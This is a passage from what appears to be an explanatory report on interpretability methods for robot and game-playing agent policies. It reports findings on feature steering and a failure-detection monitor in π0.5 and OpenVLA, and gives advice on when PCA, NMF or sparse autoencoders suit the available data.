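Even a feature that affects behaviour may do so in an unexpected way. In the robot policy π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues found a feature that was active when the arm was about to move in a particular direction. Holding it at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while random features gave 48%. The feature's name correctly predicted the movement, but using it to control the robot would have sent the arm the wrong way. Directions from supervised probes were also reversed, so the reversal seems to come from how the policy encodes movement and not from the autoencoder.

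Naming features didn't improve failure detection much either. In π0.5, a monitor that used only named features scored 0.991 at telling failed attempts from successful ones, where 1 is perfect, while one that used the full activations scored 0.988. The named-feature monitor raised half as many false alarms and lets a person see what triggered an alarm. However, explanations generated from the named features identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA attempts.

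### When PCA or NMF is the sensible first choice

The amount of data often determines which method is practical. OpenAI's two-minute recording of the Rubik's cube policy contains 1,500 time steps for 1,024 units, or about 1.5 million numbers. A sparse autoencoder with four features per unit would have about 8.4 million weights, far too many to fit to one short recording, whereas an NMF with six factors has about 15,000 entries. By comparison, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* trained its dictionaries on about 52 million activation vectors from 45,344 episodes.

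How researchers prepare the data can matter as much as how much data they use. Ahmed and colleagues describe an earlier study of robot policies that averaged all the activation vectors for each camera frame before training its autoencoders. The earlier study concluded that most features had memorised particular episodes, and it classed fewer than one in 200 features in OpenVLA as general. Ahmed and colleagues kept the vectors separate, changed the naming procedure, and found many features that held on new episodes.

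PCA is a good first step for almost any layer, including recurrent states, because it is quick and needs few decisions. It shows whether one irrelevant factor, such as lighting, dominates the recordings. NMF is a reasonable next step for a ReLU layer where a few dozen patterns might be enough, especially if the activations correspond to positions on a screen or board. Both can run on a few thousand observations, and a person can inspect every result.

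Single units are also worth examining before training a large dictionary. If they already have clear meanings, as in the Sokoban agent, a decomposition may only blur them. A sparse autoencoder makes more sense when units respond to several unrelated things, recordings are plentiful, and the concept of interest may be too rare to appear in the leading components. In that case, running PCA and NMF on the same activations takes little compute and would provide the baseline that studies of agents have so far lacked.
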